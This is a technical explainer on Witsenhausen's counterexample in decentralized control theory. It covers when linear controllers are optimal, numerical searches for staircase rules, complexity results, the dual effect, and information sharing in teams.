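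So no formula built from those ingredients can describe the optimal rule exactly. A finite neural network with the usual ReLU or tanh units can't either, because it computes a tame function. The theorem doesn't rule out every short formula, since the sine function oscillates forever and so isn't tame.

Lu and Li point out that their result concerns exact representation and doesn't imply that tame approximations perform worse by some fixed amount. In the standard case, a crate starts more than 50 metres from the centre less than once in 10²² attempts, so what the worker does with it has almost no effect on the average cost.

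### How much a linear pair loses

Lu and Li also tested the boundary numerically. For 192 combinations of k and σ, they searched for nonlinear rules that beat the best linear pair, using only the original cost and not the theorem. Some rules had 81 steps, and others were made of joined straight segments. They counted an improvement only if it was larger than one ten-millionth of the cost unit and well above the numerical error.

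The searches found improvements at 39 of the 106 points below the boundary and at none of the 86 points above it. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't locate the boundary, because a better pair also exists at the other 67 points below it. Some of the missed improvements may be confined to very rare starting positions. The search also fell short in the standard case, where its lowest cost was 0.1736, while others have reached about 0.167.

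The excess cost of using a linear pair shrinks to zero as k rises towards the boundary. For any fixed pair of rules, the cost is a straight-line function of k². The optimal cost at each k is the lowest value on any of these lines, so it changes continuously with k. At the boundary, it equals the cost of the linear pair.

Further down, the loss can be large. In *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, Başar gives a case with k² = 0.1 and σ² = 10 where the best linear pair has a cost of 0.90. Adding a 2-metre step toward the side where the crate starts lowers the cost to 0.52. At k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the linear cost is 1,100 times the quantising cost, and this ratio barely changes when σ rises to 500. For σ = 500, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) prove in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* that no pair can have a cost below 0.00032, so the best linear pair's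 cost, which is nearly 1, is at most about 3,200 times the optimum.

In all of these cases, a linear pair is not optimal. A designer who learns only this can't tell whether replacing the linear pair would eliminate nearly all of the cost or make no measurable difference. The theorem is more useful when a linear pair is optimal, because it then gives the optimal cost exactly.

### The same information with a different cost

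Whether linear rules are optimal depends on the cost function as well as on who knows what. Başar shows this by comparing Witsenhausen's problem with the *Gaussian test channel*, a standard problem in communication theory with the same information structure.

Suppose the worker reads a number x₀ from a gauge and signals it by placing a flag at position u₁ on the rail. The further the flag is from the centre, the more it costs. The operator sees the flag through the fog and has to guess the number on the gauge. As before, the worker knows only x₀ and the operator knows only u₁ + v, but

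cost = the average of k²u₁² + (x₀ − u₂)².

The best pair for this problem is linear for every k and σ, and the proof uses information theory. If P is the average squared distance of the flag from the centre, the fog lets through at most ½ log(1 + P) units of information. Guessing x₀ with an average squared error of E takes at least ½ log(σ²/E) units. The operator's guess cannot contain more information about the gauge than the view of the flag does, so E is at least σ²/(1 + P). A linear pair achieves this minimum, so no other pair with the same P can do better, and only P remains to be chosen.

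For k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best P is 24. The worker puts the flag at 0.98x₀, the operator multiplies the observed position by 0.98, and the cost is 1.96. These rules are optimal here, even though they are almost identical to the linear pair with gain 0.958 that performs so badly with the crate.

Rounding helps the crate's operator, who only has to find where the crate is now. The flag's operator has to recover the original number, and rounding would destroy part of it.

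Algebraically, the difference is a product of the two agents' choices. The crate's miss cost, (x₁ − u₂)², contains the term −2x₁u₂, which multiplies the position the worker chose by the position the operator chose. The flag's cost contains no such product. Rajesh Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that a linear pair is optimal for a family of two-agent problems without that term. The result still holds if the worker's gauge is noisy, but it does not hold in general if the agents signal several numbers at once.

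Linear rules can be optimal even when the cost contains a product term. Witsenhausen's cost always contains one, and a linear pair is still optimal on and above Lu and Li's boundary.

### The worst case instead of the average

Linear rules also win if the designer keeps the crate problem but judges the rules by their worst result. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, drops the assumption of Gaussian noise and looks at the ratio

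(k²u₁² + x₂²) / ((x₀/σ)² + v²).

The numerator is the cost of a single attempt, and the denominator measures how large the disturbances were. The designer wants to minimize the ratio's largest possible value, whose square root is called the *induced norm*. Rotkowitz proves that a linear pair is optimal by this standard for all values of k and σ.

The core of the proof is short. If there is no disturbance at all, neither agent may do anything, because any cost divided by zero is infinite. Now take any pair of rules that passes this test and start the crate at x₀ = 1. The worker moves it to some position x₁. Let the fog error be exactly −x₁, so that the crate appears to be at 0. The operator lowers the hook at 0 and misses by x₁. The ratio is

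(k²(x₁ − 1)² + x₁²) / (1/σ² + x₁²),

whatever the rules do elsewhere. In the standard case, the worker can make this as low as 0.819 by choosing x₁ = 0.181. The linear pair in which the worker multiplies by 0.181 and the operator by 0.819 never exceeds that ratio for any disturbance, so no nonlinear pair can beat it.

Marks do badly by this standard. Under the two-level rule, a crate that starts a millimetre from the centre with no fog error needs a push of almost 5 metres, so the ratio has no upper limit. With marks every 7 metres, if the crate starts at the centre, a fog error just over 3.5 metres causes a miss of 7 metres and a ratio of nearly 4.

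This result led the control theorist John Doyle to ask whether Witsenhausen's counterexample is relevant, since the worst-case version is easier to solve and needs fewer assumptions. Grover and colleagues reply that it needs fewer assumptions because it ignores what engineers usually know. The induced norm allows disturbances of any size and lets the starting position and the noise combine in the most damaging way. Engineers normally know at least a rough limit on the noise, and with such a limit marks again beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

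The standard case illustrates how much ignoring that knowledge can raise the average cost. If the disturbances are Gaussian, the pair that is optimal for the worst case has an average cost of about 1.37, which is more than the 0.96 of the linear pair with the lowest average cost and about eight times the cost of the nonlinear pair that Lu and Li's search found.

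## Can the best controllers be computed or learned?

On or above Lu and Li's boundary, a computer can find the best pair by solving one equation for the worker's gain. Below the boundary, every optimal rule is nonlinear and not tame, and researchers have had to search for good pairs. The results that follow are for the standard case, k = 0.2 and σ = 5, unless other values are given.

### The search on the standard case

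*Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) lists the costs that earlier methods had reached. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) extends the list.

| Method | Year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear pair | – | 0.96 |
| Two marks at ±5 | 1968 | 0.4043 |
| Ordinal optimisation | 1999 | 0.1926 |
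| Approximating networks | 2001 | 0.1701 |
| Hierarchical search | 2001 | 0.1673 |
| Learning in a game | 2009 | 0.16708 |
| Alternating updates | 2012 | 0.166925 |
| Deterministic annealing | 2014 | 0.166923 |

Most of the improvement came from adding marks. *An ordinal optimization approach to optimal control problems* (1999) more than halved Witsenhausen's cost with a staircase of flat steps. In *Numerical solutions to the Witsenhausen counterexample by approximating networks* (2001), Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli wrote both controllers as weighted sums of adjustable basis functions, much like small neural networks, and tuned the parameters. Their search was the first to suggest that the steps should slope. In *The Witsenhausen counterexample* (2001), Lau, Lee and Ho first found a good flat staircase, then split each step into smaller ones to imitate a slope, reaching a cost 13% below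 the 1999 figure.

Li and colleagues limited the rules to a finite grid and treated the search as a game in which all players share one cost. Each player keeps a record of how well each option would have done against the others' choices, giving less weight to rounds as they get older. It usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes repeats its last choice, which keeps the players from all switching at once.

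Kron and colleagues optimized the two controllers in turn. They held the operator's rule fixed and found the best final position for each of 400,000 random starting positions. Then they held the worker's rule fixed, computed the operator's best estimate, and repeated the cycle. They began with k = 3 and lowered it in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. The final positions had to lie on a grid, and refining its spacing from 25 centimetres to 4 millimetres lowered the cost from 0.1787 to 0.1669.

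Annealing starts with a random rule and slowly removes the randomness. Mehmetoglu and colleagues gave the worker several straight-line rules and, for each starting position, a probability of using each one. They minimised the cost minus T times the entropy, where T is a "temperature" and entropy measures how random the choice is. When T is high, all the lines coincide. As T falls, they split, and each split adds a step. The cost fell from 0.351 at T = 5 to 0.190 at T = 0.275 and 0.173 at T = 0.153. The method has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum.

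The last two records in the table differ by about one part in 100,000, but the choice of method can matter much more on problems that fewer people have studied. *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2016) also covers a version in which the worker can both move the crate and send the operator a weak, noisy message. At one message strength, the cost was 0.696 with the best linear rules, 0.149 with earlier staircase rules and 0.079 with the rules found by annealing.

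Newer methods assume less about the shape of the rules. *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample* (2017) derives conditions that an optimal rule must satisfy and uses them to guide the search, without choosing a family of functions in advance. According to *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems* (2019), that algorithm outperformed all previous attempts. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* writes the two best-reply conditions as a pair of integral equations and solves them numerically. The linear pairs with gains 0.042 and 0.958 also satisfy these equations, so the costs of different solutions still have to be compared.

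### Sloping steps

The searches agree on a staircase whose steps slope slightly upwards, because stopping just short of a mark saves effort, as it did with two marks. If the operator is sure to aim at a mark m, the worker should minimise

k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − m)²,

which gives x₁ = (k²x₀ + m)/(1 + k²). The slope of each step is therefore about k²/(1 + k²), or 0.038 in the standard case. A crate that starts 3 metres from its mark ends up about 12 centimetres short of it, and the combined penalty for the push and the miss falls by about 4%.

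The slope rises towards 1 as k grows. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain the sloping staircase as a mixture of two plans. When pushing is lightly penalised, the worker should put the crate on a mark. When it is heavily penalised, the worker can choose from a few fixed push sizes, which preserves most differences between starting positions. In their simulations with σ² = 10, a rule with four push sizes beat the best linear rule when the average squared push was small. They concluded that linear pairs are suboptimal for every k at this σ. This conclusion is too broad, because Lu and Li's theorem shows that a linear pair is optimal there once k reaches about 1.95.

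The steps are also very slightly curved. Mehmetoglu and colleagues reported straight steps in 2014 but found small deviations from a straight line in 2016. This agrees with Wu and Verdú's proof that a rule made of straight segments cannot be exactly optimal. The record rule has five steps on the positive side. Removing the fifth raises the cost by only 0.0000003, because crates rarely start that far out.

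Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem*, proved that some sloping staircases are local minima. Their theorem covers σ of at least 300, kσ between about 0.7 and 1, and staircases with at least 51 steps. The proof uses a class of staircases whose steps have slopes close to k²/(1 + k²). If the worker uses a rule from this class and the operator replies optimally, the worker's best reply to the operator is also in the class. The lowest-cost rule in the class and the operator's reply to it are therefore person-by-person optimal, meaning that changing only one of the two rules cannot lower the cost. They also showed that small changes to both rules at once cannot lower it either.

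Some of these local minima have a cost within a constant factor of the optimum. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie expect the result to hold for much smaller σ, but they have not proved it for the standard case.

### How much lower could the cost be?

Different searches agree closely, which suggests that 0.167 is near the optimum. Proving this would require a tight lower bound. Grover and colleagues derived one by treating the operator's action as an estimate of where the crate started.

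Let P be the average squared push and S the average squared miss. The hook is typically √S from the crate, and the crate is typically √P from its starting position. By the triangle inequality, the typical distance between the hook and the starting position is at most √P + √S. But, as in the flag problem, information theory limits how well anyone can estimate the starting position through the fog. The average squared error is at least

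κ = σ²/((σ + √P)² + 1).

So √P + √S must be at least √κ, and when √κ is larger than √P, the average squared miss S is at least (√κ − √P)². In the standard case, no pair of controllers can therefore have a cost below about 0.028. The best known cost is about six times this bound.

This bound is weak when k is very small, because pushes large enough to bring √P above √κ then carry little penalty, and for such pushes the formula no longer rules out perfect aim. Grover and colleagues strengthened it by using the fact that ordinary fog sometimes produces errors typical of much thicker fog. They applied the bound to a hypothetical thicker fog, then scaled it down to allow for how rarely the real fog produces such errors. For k = 0.01 and σ = 500, this gives the bound of 0.00032 quoted earlier, up from about 0.0001. A staircase with marks 9.9 metres apart achieves 0.00089, less than three times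 the bound.

They then compared the bound with the lowest cost achieved by three simple plans: leave the crate alone, push it to the centre, or push it to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced marks. In their numerical calculations, the best of these plans never costs more than eight times the optimum, whatever k and σ are. Their written proof gives a factor of 100. A designer who can use marks can therefore guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the optimum, which Mitter and Sahai's examples rule out for linear pairs.

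The factor of eight is a worst case, and simple staircases often do much better. In the standard case, a staircase with evenly spaced, sloping steps has a cost of 0.1674, within 0.3% of the lowest known cost, and takes only a handful of numbers to describe. Sloping the steps instead of keeping them flat lowers the cost by up to 15%, depending on k and σ, and helps most when k is about 0.6. But staircases of any kind improve less on linear controllers at that k. For k = 0.63 and σ = 5, the 2016 annealing search found a cost of 0.844, compared with 0.961 for the best linear pair.

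### Why learners can stop at a linear pair

Suppose the worker and the operator each learn by making small corrections that reduce the shared cost. If both start with linear rules and use suitable step sizes, they fall into the best-reply trap and settle at the linear pair with gain 0.958 or the one with gain 0.042. The two pairs differ in how stable they are when the learners' rules are not exactly linear.

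At the 0.958 pair, a slight irregularity is enough to free them. Let the worker add a small ripple, a·sin(ωx₀), to the crate's final position. The ripple raises the push cost by k²a²/2, and it gains nothing if the operator ignores it. But it makes some crate positions slightly more common than others. An operator who adjusts to this lowers the miss cost by about

ω⁴e^(−ω²) × a²/2.

The saving is largest, at 0.27a², when ω = √2, which makes the ripple repeat every 4.4 metres. The extra push cost is then only 0.02a². Once the operator has adjusted, the worker does better with a larger ripple, and the operator then adjusts further. At first, each full round of best replies multiplies the ripple by about 13. The linear pair is a saddle point because changing either rule alone raises the cost, but some small changes to both lower it.

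At the 0.042 pair, a small ripple of any wavelength raises the cost. The worker already pushes nearly every crate to within half a metre of the centre, so better estimates would lower the operator's cost very little. Learners that reach this pair will stay there unless something moves them far from it.

A larger k can also make the nearly hands-off linear pair stable. For large σ, small ripples no longer improve it once k exceeds 2/e (about 0.74), but linear pairs remain suboptimal until k is close to 2. A linear pair can therefore be stable under small changes without being the best pair. Lu and Li make a similar point about a 2026 analysis by Zhu, which tests linear solutions for this kind of stability.

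The methods that escape these traps make large enough changes and let both rules adapt to them. Kron and colleagues lowered k from 3, where a linear pair is optimal, and saw steps appear when it reached 0.4–0.6. The first irregularities probably came from their grid, which prevented the worker's rule from being exactly linear. Runs from different random starting positions ended with three, three and a half or four steps on the positive side (a half step is one that straddles the centre). The costs of these solutions differed by less than 0.02%, so finding a staircase at all mattered far more here than finding a particular one. Annealing makes the result depend less on the starting rule by letting the worker try several rules at random before settling on one.

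Another option is to recompute the operator's best reply after every change to the worker's rule. The benefit of a ripple then shows up as soon as the worker tries one. This requires a designer who controls the training of both agents.

All the methods in the table also used the known cost formula and noise distribution. Agents that learn by trial and error would struggle more. At the 0.958 pair, a ripple with a = 0.1 lowers the average cost by only about 0.0025 after the operator adjusts. The cost varies so much between attempts that estimating the average to that accuracy takes about 300,000 attempts. Larger experiments would show a clearer difference, but only if the operator had time to adjust before the worker gave up on the new rule.

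### What the hardness theorems cover

In principle, a computer can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that optimal rules for suitable finite-grid versions of Witsenhausen's problem approach the true optimum as the grid becomes finer and wider. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of grid points, so trying them all soon becomes impossible.

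Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) showed in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that probably no fast method solves every finite version of the problem. In their version, all positions are whole numbers, and the input includes probability tables for the starting position and the noise. Deciding whether some pair of rules has a cost below a given amount is *NP-complete*, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody has found one.

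Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) shows this by turning a graph-colouring problem into a crate problem. Each possible starting position is a point in a network. Olshevsky chooses the noise so that two crates from linked points can look the same to the operator if the worker pushes them by the same amount. The penalty for a miss is so large that the operator must never confuse two crates. The worker must therefore give linked points different pushes, just as someone colouring a map gives neighbouring countries different colours. With n starting positions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of nearly n² of the optimum, unless P = NP.

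This hardness result does not conflict with the factor of eight, which applies to Gaussian starting positions and noise. Olshevsky's distributions are built to encode difficult networks, while the Gaussian problem has only two numbers to vary. Olshevsky says that such hardness results have no implications for Witsenhausen's original problem. But unless P = NP, they do rule out a quickly computable formula for the best rules that works for every distribution.

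Hardness theorems of this kind concern a whole family of inputs. They don't show that any one finite instance is hard, because a program could store its answer. But a single continuous problem can be hard if the work needed grows too quickly with the accuracy required. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that, if P ≠ NP, a two-agent team problem of this type exists, even with a continuous cost function. They construct it by encoding an infinite sequence of difficult finite problems in one cost function. No one has proved a similar result for Witsenhausen's Gaussian problem.

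Finding the best controllers can be even harder for teams that act repeatedly. AI researchers often model these teams as *decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes*, or Dec-POMDPs. The system has a finite number of states, and at every step each agent receives a private observation and chooses an action. All the agents share one reward. An agent's rule has to specify an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 such sequences and about 10³⁰⁸ possible rules for each agent.

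*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that solving decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs) over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

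A particular team may still be easy to plan for, especially if its agents interact in limited ways. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers teams whose combined observations reveal the full state. If no agent's actions affect another agent's state or observations, the planning problem is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, a computer can find the best rules in polynomial time. Witsenhausen's problem lacks this independence because the worker's push changes what the operator sees.

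## Why does separating estimation from control fail?

The designer of the heating controller can build the filter first and choose the gain afterwards, because the controller's actions cancel out of the estimation error. This doesn't work in the crate problem, because the worker's push changes how accurately the operator can locate the crate, and the operator must know the worker's rule to interpret the view through the fog.

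### Acting in order to learn

An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and how well the controller can estimate the state later. The term comes from the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, and the effect can occur with a single controller. Suppose a controller doesn't know the strength θ of its heater. It applies power u and reads y = θu + noise, so it learns nothing about θ if it leaves the heater off. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies this equation. If θ has variance P beforehand and the noise has variance 1, the variance of θ afterwards is P/(1 + Pu²). Starting from P = 1, a power of 1 halves the variance and a power of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

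Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured what a controller loses by ignoring this. In their two-step example, the state x becomes 0.7x + bu + 3.5 plus a little noise, and the controller tries to keep x near zero with small inputs u. It sees x exactly but doesn't know b. In one case, b has mean 0 and variance 0.5, so an input is as likely to push the state up as down. A certainty-equivalent controller treats b as zero and applies no input, so it learns nothing about b and applies no input at the second step either. Its average cost is 24.1. The best first input is 1.67, which shows the controller roughly what b is in time for the second step and lowers the average cost to 17.6.

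This is called *probing*. Uncertainty can also be a reason for *caution*, because a large input has unpredictable results if the controller barely knows its effect. When the mean of b was −0.5, the certainty-equivalent first input was 5.30, more than twice the best input, and the cost was 17.2 instead of 12.5.

### The link with certainty equivalence

In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem about a single controller with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and either linear or nonlinear sensors. They showed that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the variance of the estimation error doesn't depend on past actions.

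The "if" half is correct and explains why the heating controller works. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. Their controller gets no reading at the first step and learns only the sign of the state at the second. The state starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 1 is added between the steps. If the first action is also added to the state, an action of 0 leaves an average error variance of 0.73 after the second reading. An action of 2 leaves 1.41, because the state is then very likely to be positive and learning its sign adds little information. The action therefore affects how accurate the estimate is. But certainty equivalence still holds, because the best action for learning is 0, and a certainty-equivalent controller already chooses 0 when its estimate is 0.

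They also showed that the original condition is stricter than necessary. Certainty equivalence holds if the error variance is the same for all controllers in some set that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. For example, a thermometer might be exact up to some limit and noisy beyond it, in a room where disturbances are bounded and the usual controller never lets the temperature reach the limit. An extreme action could push the temperature past the limit and make the readings noisy, so the original condition fails, but certainty equivalence still holds.

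Better estimates matter only if they change what happens later. Suppose the future cost will be θ² whatever the controller does. Its expected value is m² + P, where m is the current estimate of θ and P is the variance of θ given what the controller knows. An experiment that lowers P raises the expected value of m² by the same amount, so the expected cost doesn't change and the controller has no reason to experiment. Wang and colleagues prove that, for their model and for well-behaved cost functions, the next input has no effect on the expected future cost if and only if that cost is the average of some fixed function of θ.

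A dual effect can also arise through the sensors. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines sensors whose noise depends on the state, so a controller has a reason to steer towards states where its measurements are less noisy. In *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues found a dual effect in systems where a scheduler uses the state to decide which measurements to send over a network. For example, if the scheduler sends a reading only when the state is large, the controller's own actions affect when it gets the next reading. Removing past actions from the scheduling rule restores certainty equivalence, but the resulting scheduler is suboptimal.

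### Where the crate problem breaks the condition

The physics of the crate problem does not create a dual effect. If the worker and the operator agree that the worker will push every crate 3 metres to the right, the operator can subtract 3 from the apparent position. In the standard case, this gives an error variance of 0.962, the same as with no push.

The operator can't subtract a push that depends on the unknown starting position, so the worker's choice of rule affects the estimate. The variance is 0.042 if the worker multiplies every starting position by 0.042, and about 0.00002 if the worker uses marks at ±5.

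Certainty equivalence performs badly here. Without fog, the best plan is to leave the crate alone and put the hook at the crate's position. Using the same plan in fog, with the operator's estimate in place of the true position, gives a cost nearly six times the best known one. The operator's part of this plan is sound, but the worker's part ignores how a push could improve the operator's estimate.

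### The same reading under two rules

A smaller version of the problem shows why the operator needs to know the worker's rule. The crate starts at 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres, with equal probability, and the worker can push it only by a whole number of metres. The fog adds 0 or 1 metre to the position the operator sees, also with equal probability. The worker might round odd positions down, leaving the crate at 0 or 2, or round even positions up, leaving it at 1 or 3. The table shows where the crate is for each reading.

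| Operator's reading | Worker rounds down | Worker rounds up | Worker leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | cannot occur | 3 | 3 |

A reading of 2 means the crate is certainly at 2 under one rule and certainly at 1 under another. If the worker does nothing, the crate could be at 1 or 2.

Knowing how far the worker pushed wouldn't be enough for the operator to locate the crate. Suppose the reading is 2 and the operator knows that the worker didn't push. The crate is still where it started, which is 2 if the worker rounds down and 1 if the worker rounds up. A single controller with perfect memory doesn't have this problem, because it has seen every reading that its past actions were based on.

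Suppose a one-metre push has a penalty of 0.1 and a one-metre miss has a penalty of 1. If the operator knows which rounding rule the worker is using, the average penalty is 0.05 under either rule, and no other pair of rules with whole-metre pushes does better. If the worker rounds up but the operator assumes rounding down, and so treats a reading of 4 as a crate at 2, the operator misses by a metre every time. The average penalty is then 1.05, even though each agent's rule belongs to an optimal pair.

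The designer therefore can't build the operator's estimator before choosing the worker's rule. The designer also can't choose the worker's rule first, because the usefulness of a push depends on how the operator will interpret the result.

### Sharing after a delay

Many teams share some of their information but not all of it. Suppose each agent keeps a private log of its readings and actions, and each entry reaches a shared log d steps later. In 1971, Witsenhausen conjectured that a form of separation would still hold with this delay. Each agent would need only its own unshared entries and a probability distribution for the state at the point where the shared log ends. Anyone can compute that distribution without knowing the agents' rules, because the shared log contains every action up to that point.

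In 1978, Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved that the conjecture is true for a one-step delay and gave a counterexample for longer delays. With a one-step delay, everything an agent's partner knows is in the shared log except its latest reading, which it hasn't acted on yet. With a two-step delay, the partner has already acted on a reading that isn't in the log yet. To work out how that action affected the state, the agent has to know the partner's rule.

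That rule may have depended on old log entries. For example, the worker might have rounded down instead of up because of an entry from last week. Later entries can make that entry useless for estimating where the crate was when the shared log ended, but the operator still needs it to know whether a reading of 2 means a crate at 2 or at 1. A distribution for the old state alone doesn't include which way the worker rounded.

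*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a version that holds for any delay. Each agent can act optimally using its own private log and a larger distribution, conditioned on the shared log, over the current state and every agent's private log. Unlike Witsenhausen's distribution, this one depends on the rules the agents have been using.

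For LQG teams with a delay of two steps or more, the best controllers are in general not linear. Even the best linear controllers are too hard to compute, according to Nguyen and Malikopoulos (2026) in *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams*. They instead start with a reasonable linear pair and use gradient descent to adjust each agent's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to its private data. In an example with two agents and a five-step delay, this lowered the cost by 28%. The search stops when neither agent can lower the cost by slightly changing its own gains, so it could miss improvements that require both agents to change together.

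### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Nayyar and colleagues derived their result using the *common-information approach*, which turns a team problem into a problem for one imaginary decision-maker. Mahajan and Mannan note that others had used variations of it in particular cases, such as periodic sharing.

In a small example, two agents each act once. Both see the same yes-or-no signal, each also sees a private yes-or-no signal, and each has two possible actions. An agent can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and there are 256 pairs of rules. Now suppose a coordinator sees only the common signal. Because the best actions may depend on the private signals, the coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, such as "act if your private signal is yes, otherwise wait". Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to compare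 for each value of the common signal, or 32 in total.

For a team that acts repeatedly, the method has five steps.

1. Divide what the agents know into a shared memory and each agent's private data.
2. Introduce a coordinator who sees only the shared memory and gives every agent a prescription at each step.
3. Let the coordinator keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the current state and all the private data. It updates the belief using each new shared entry and the prescriptions it has already given.
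4. Work backwards from the last step. For every possible belief, find the prescriptions with the lowest sum of current cost and expected future cost.
5. Remove the coordinator. It used only common information, so each agent can repeat its calculations, find its own prescription and apply it to its private data.

The fourth step is a *dynamic programme*, a calculation that splits one large choice of rules for all times into a sequence of smaller choices:

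V_t(belief) = min over prescriptions of E[cost now + V_{t+1}(next belief)].

Here V_t is the lowest expected cost from time t onwards. The calculation is possible because the coordinator is a single decision-maker with perfect memory. If the shared memory lost old entries, the coordinator couldn't update its belief in this way and the theorem would fail.

The agents' private beliefs can't replace the coordinator's belief. Each agent has to estimate the state and predict what the others will do, and agents with different data generally make inconsistent predictions. The coordinator's belief uses only common data, so every agent can compute it. The agents still don't know each other's actions, but they know the exact rule each one uses to turn private data into an action.

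The agents also have to break ties in the same way. In the small crate problem, rounding down and rounding up are equally good. Two agents who solve the coordinator's problem separately could choose different solutions, and the operator would then miss every crate.

Basing actions on the common belief and private data is guaranteed to be good enough only if all the agents do it together. If one agent uses every detail of the shared log, its partner may need every detail too, to predict what it will do. Improving one agent at a time therefore could not have led to this result.

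### What remains difficult

The dynamic programme can still be enormous, because the coordinator chooses a complete rule for each agent where an ordinary controller would choose a single action. Suppose that readings and actions are again yes or no and that agents share their data after d steps. A prescription has to specify an action for each of the 2^d combinations of unshared readings. (An agent's own recent actions add nothing, because they follow from the readings and the earlier prescriptions.)

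| Delay in steps | Combinations of unshared readings | Prescriptions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The coordinator must compare pairs of these prescriptions for every possible belief, and each belief is a distribution over all the states and private logs.

In Witsenhausen's problem, the agents share no observations, so the coordinator has none to use. It must begin by choosing the worker's entire rule, which assigns a final position to every possible starting position. Choosing the operator's rule is easy, but choosing the worker's requires the same search over distributions of final positions as before, with the same local minima. The method doesn't make the best rule linear or any easier to find.

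The coordinator's estimates also depend on its strategy. It can compute them because it remembers its prescriptions, as the heating controller remembers its actions. Unlike those actions, however, the prescriptions don't cancel out of the estimation error. The crate is much easier to locate if the coordinator tells the worker to use marks than if it tells the worker to leave the crate alone. The coordinator therefore has to weigh the dual effect of its prescriptions, and signalling between two agents becomes probing by one decision-maker.

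Whether beliefs depend on past rules also affects how much computation is needed. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams of AI agents that learn both how to act and what to tell each other, with a penalty for each message. Liu, You and Zhang show that such problems are intractable in general if the information structure is nonclassical before the extra messages. They therefore concentrate on *quasi-classical* structures, another name for partially nested ones. Under further conditions on what the agents may share, they convert these problems into ones where the common belief doesn't depend on the agents' earlier rules. For several examples, their planning and learning algorithms then run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

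## How much must agents share before linear controllers are optimal again?

If the operator in the crate problem also knew the crate's starting position, linear rules would bring the cost to zero. Real teams usually share only some of their information. Two theorems, from 1962 and 1972, describe how much information is enough to make linear rules optimal for any cost weights.

### When no action affects a reading

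Two heaters stand in a room that is x degrees too warm, where x has variance 1. Each has its own thermometer, with independent noise of variance 1. They act once, at the same moment, without communicating, and

cost = the average of (x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

This is a *static team*, meaning that no agent's action affects what any agent observes. Roy Radner proved in 1962 that if such a team's readings are Gaussian and its cost is quadratic and strictly convex in the actions, exactly one set of rules is optimal, and it is linear. Here each heater should multiply its reading by −0.2, for a cost of 0.60. Sharing the two readings would lower the cost to 0.56, but without sharing, no nonlinear rules can do better than 0.60.

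To see why, suppose both heaters use the best linear rules. The slope of the cost with respect to u₁ is proportional to g = x + 2u₁ + u₂. If g were correlated with heater 1's reading, a small change in heater 1's gain would lower the cost, so at the best gain the correlation is zero. Because g and the reading are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation means they are independent, so the average of g is zero at every reading. Heater 1 therefore can't lower the cost by switching to a nonlinear rule, and the same holds for heater 2. Because the cost is bowl-shaped, changing both rules together doesn't help either.

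That last step fails for the crate, where a new rule for the worker also changes what the operator sees.

### Subtracting what the other agent did

Ho and Chu's 1972 theorem extends Radner's result to teams whose members' actions affect each other's readings. If an LQG team is partially nested, it has a unique optimal set of rules, and they are linear. As Rotkowitz explains, influence counts even when it passes through other agents, and the theorem assumes that no chain of influence leads back to the agent that started it.

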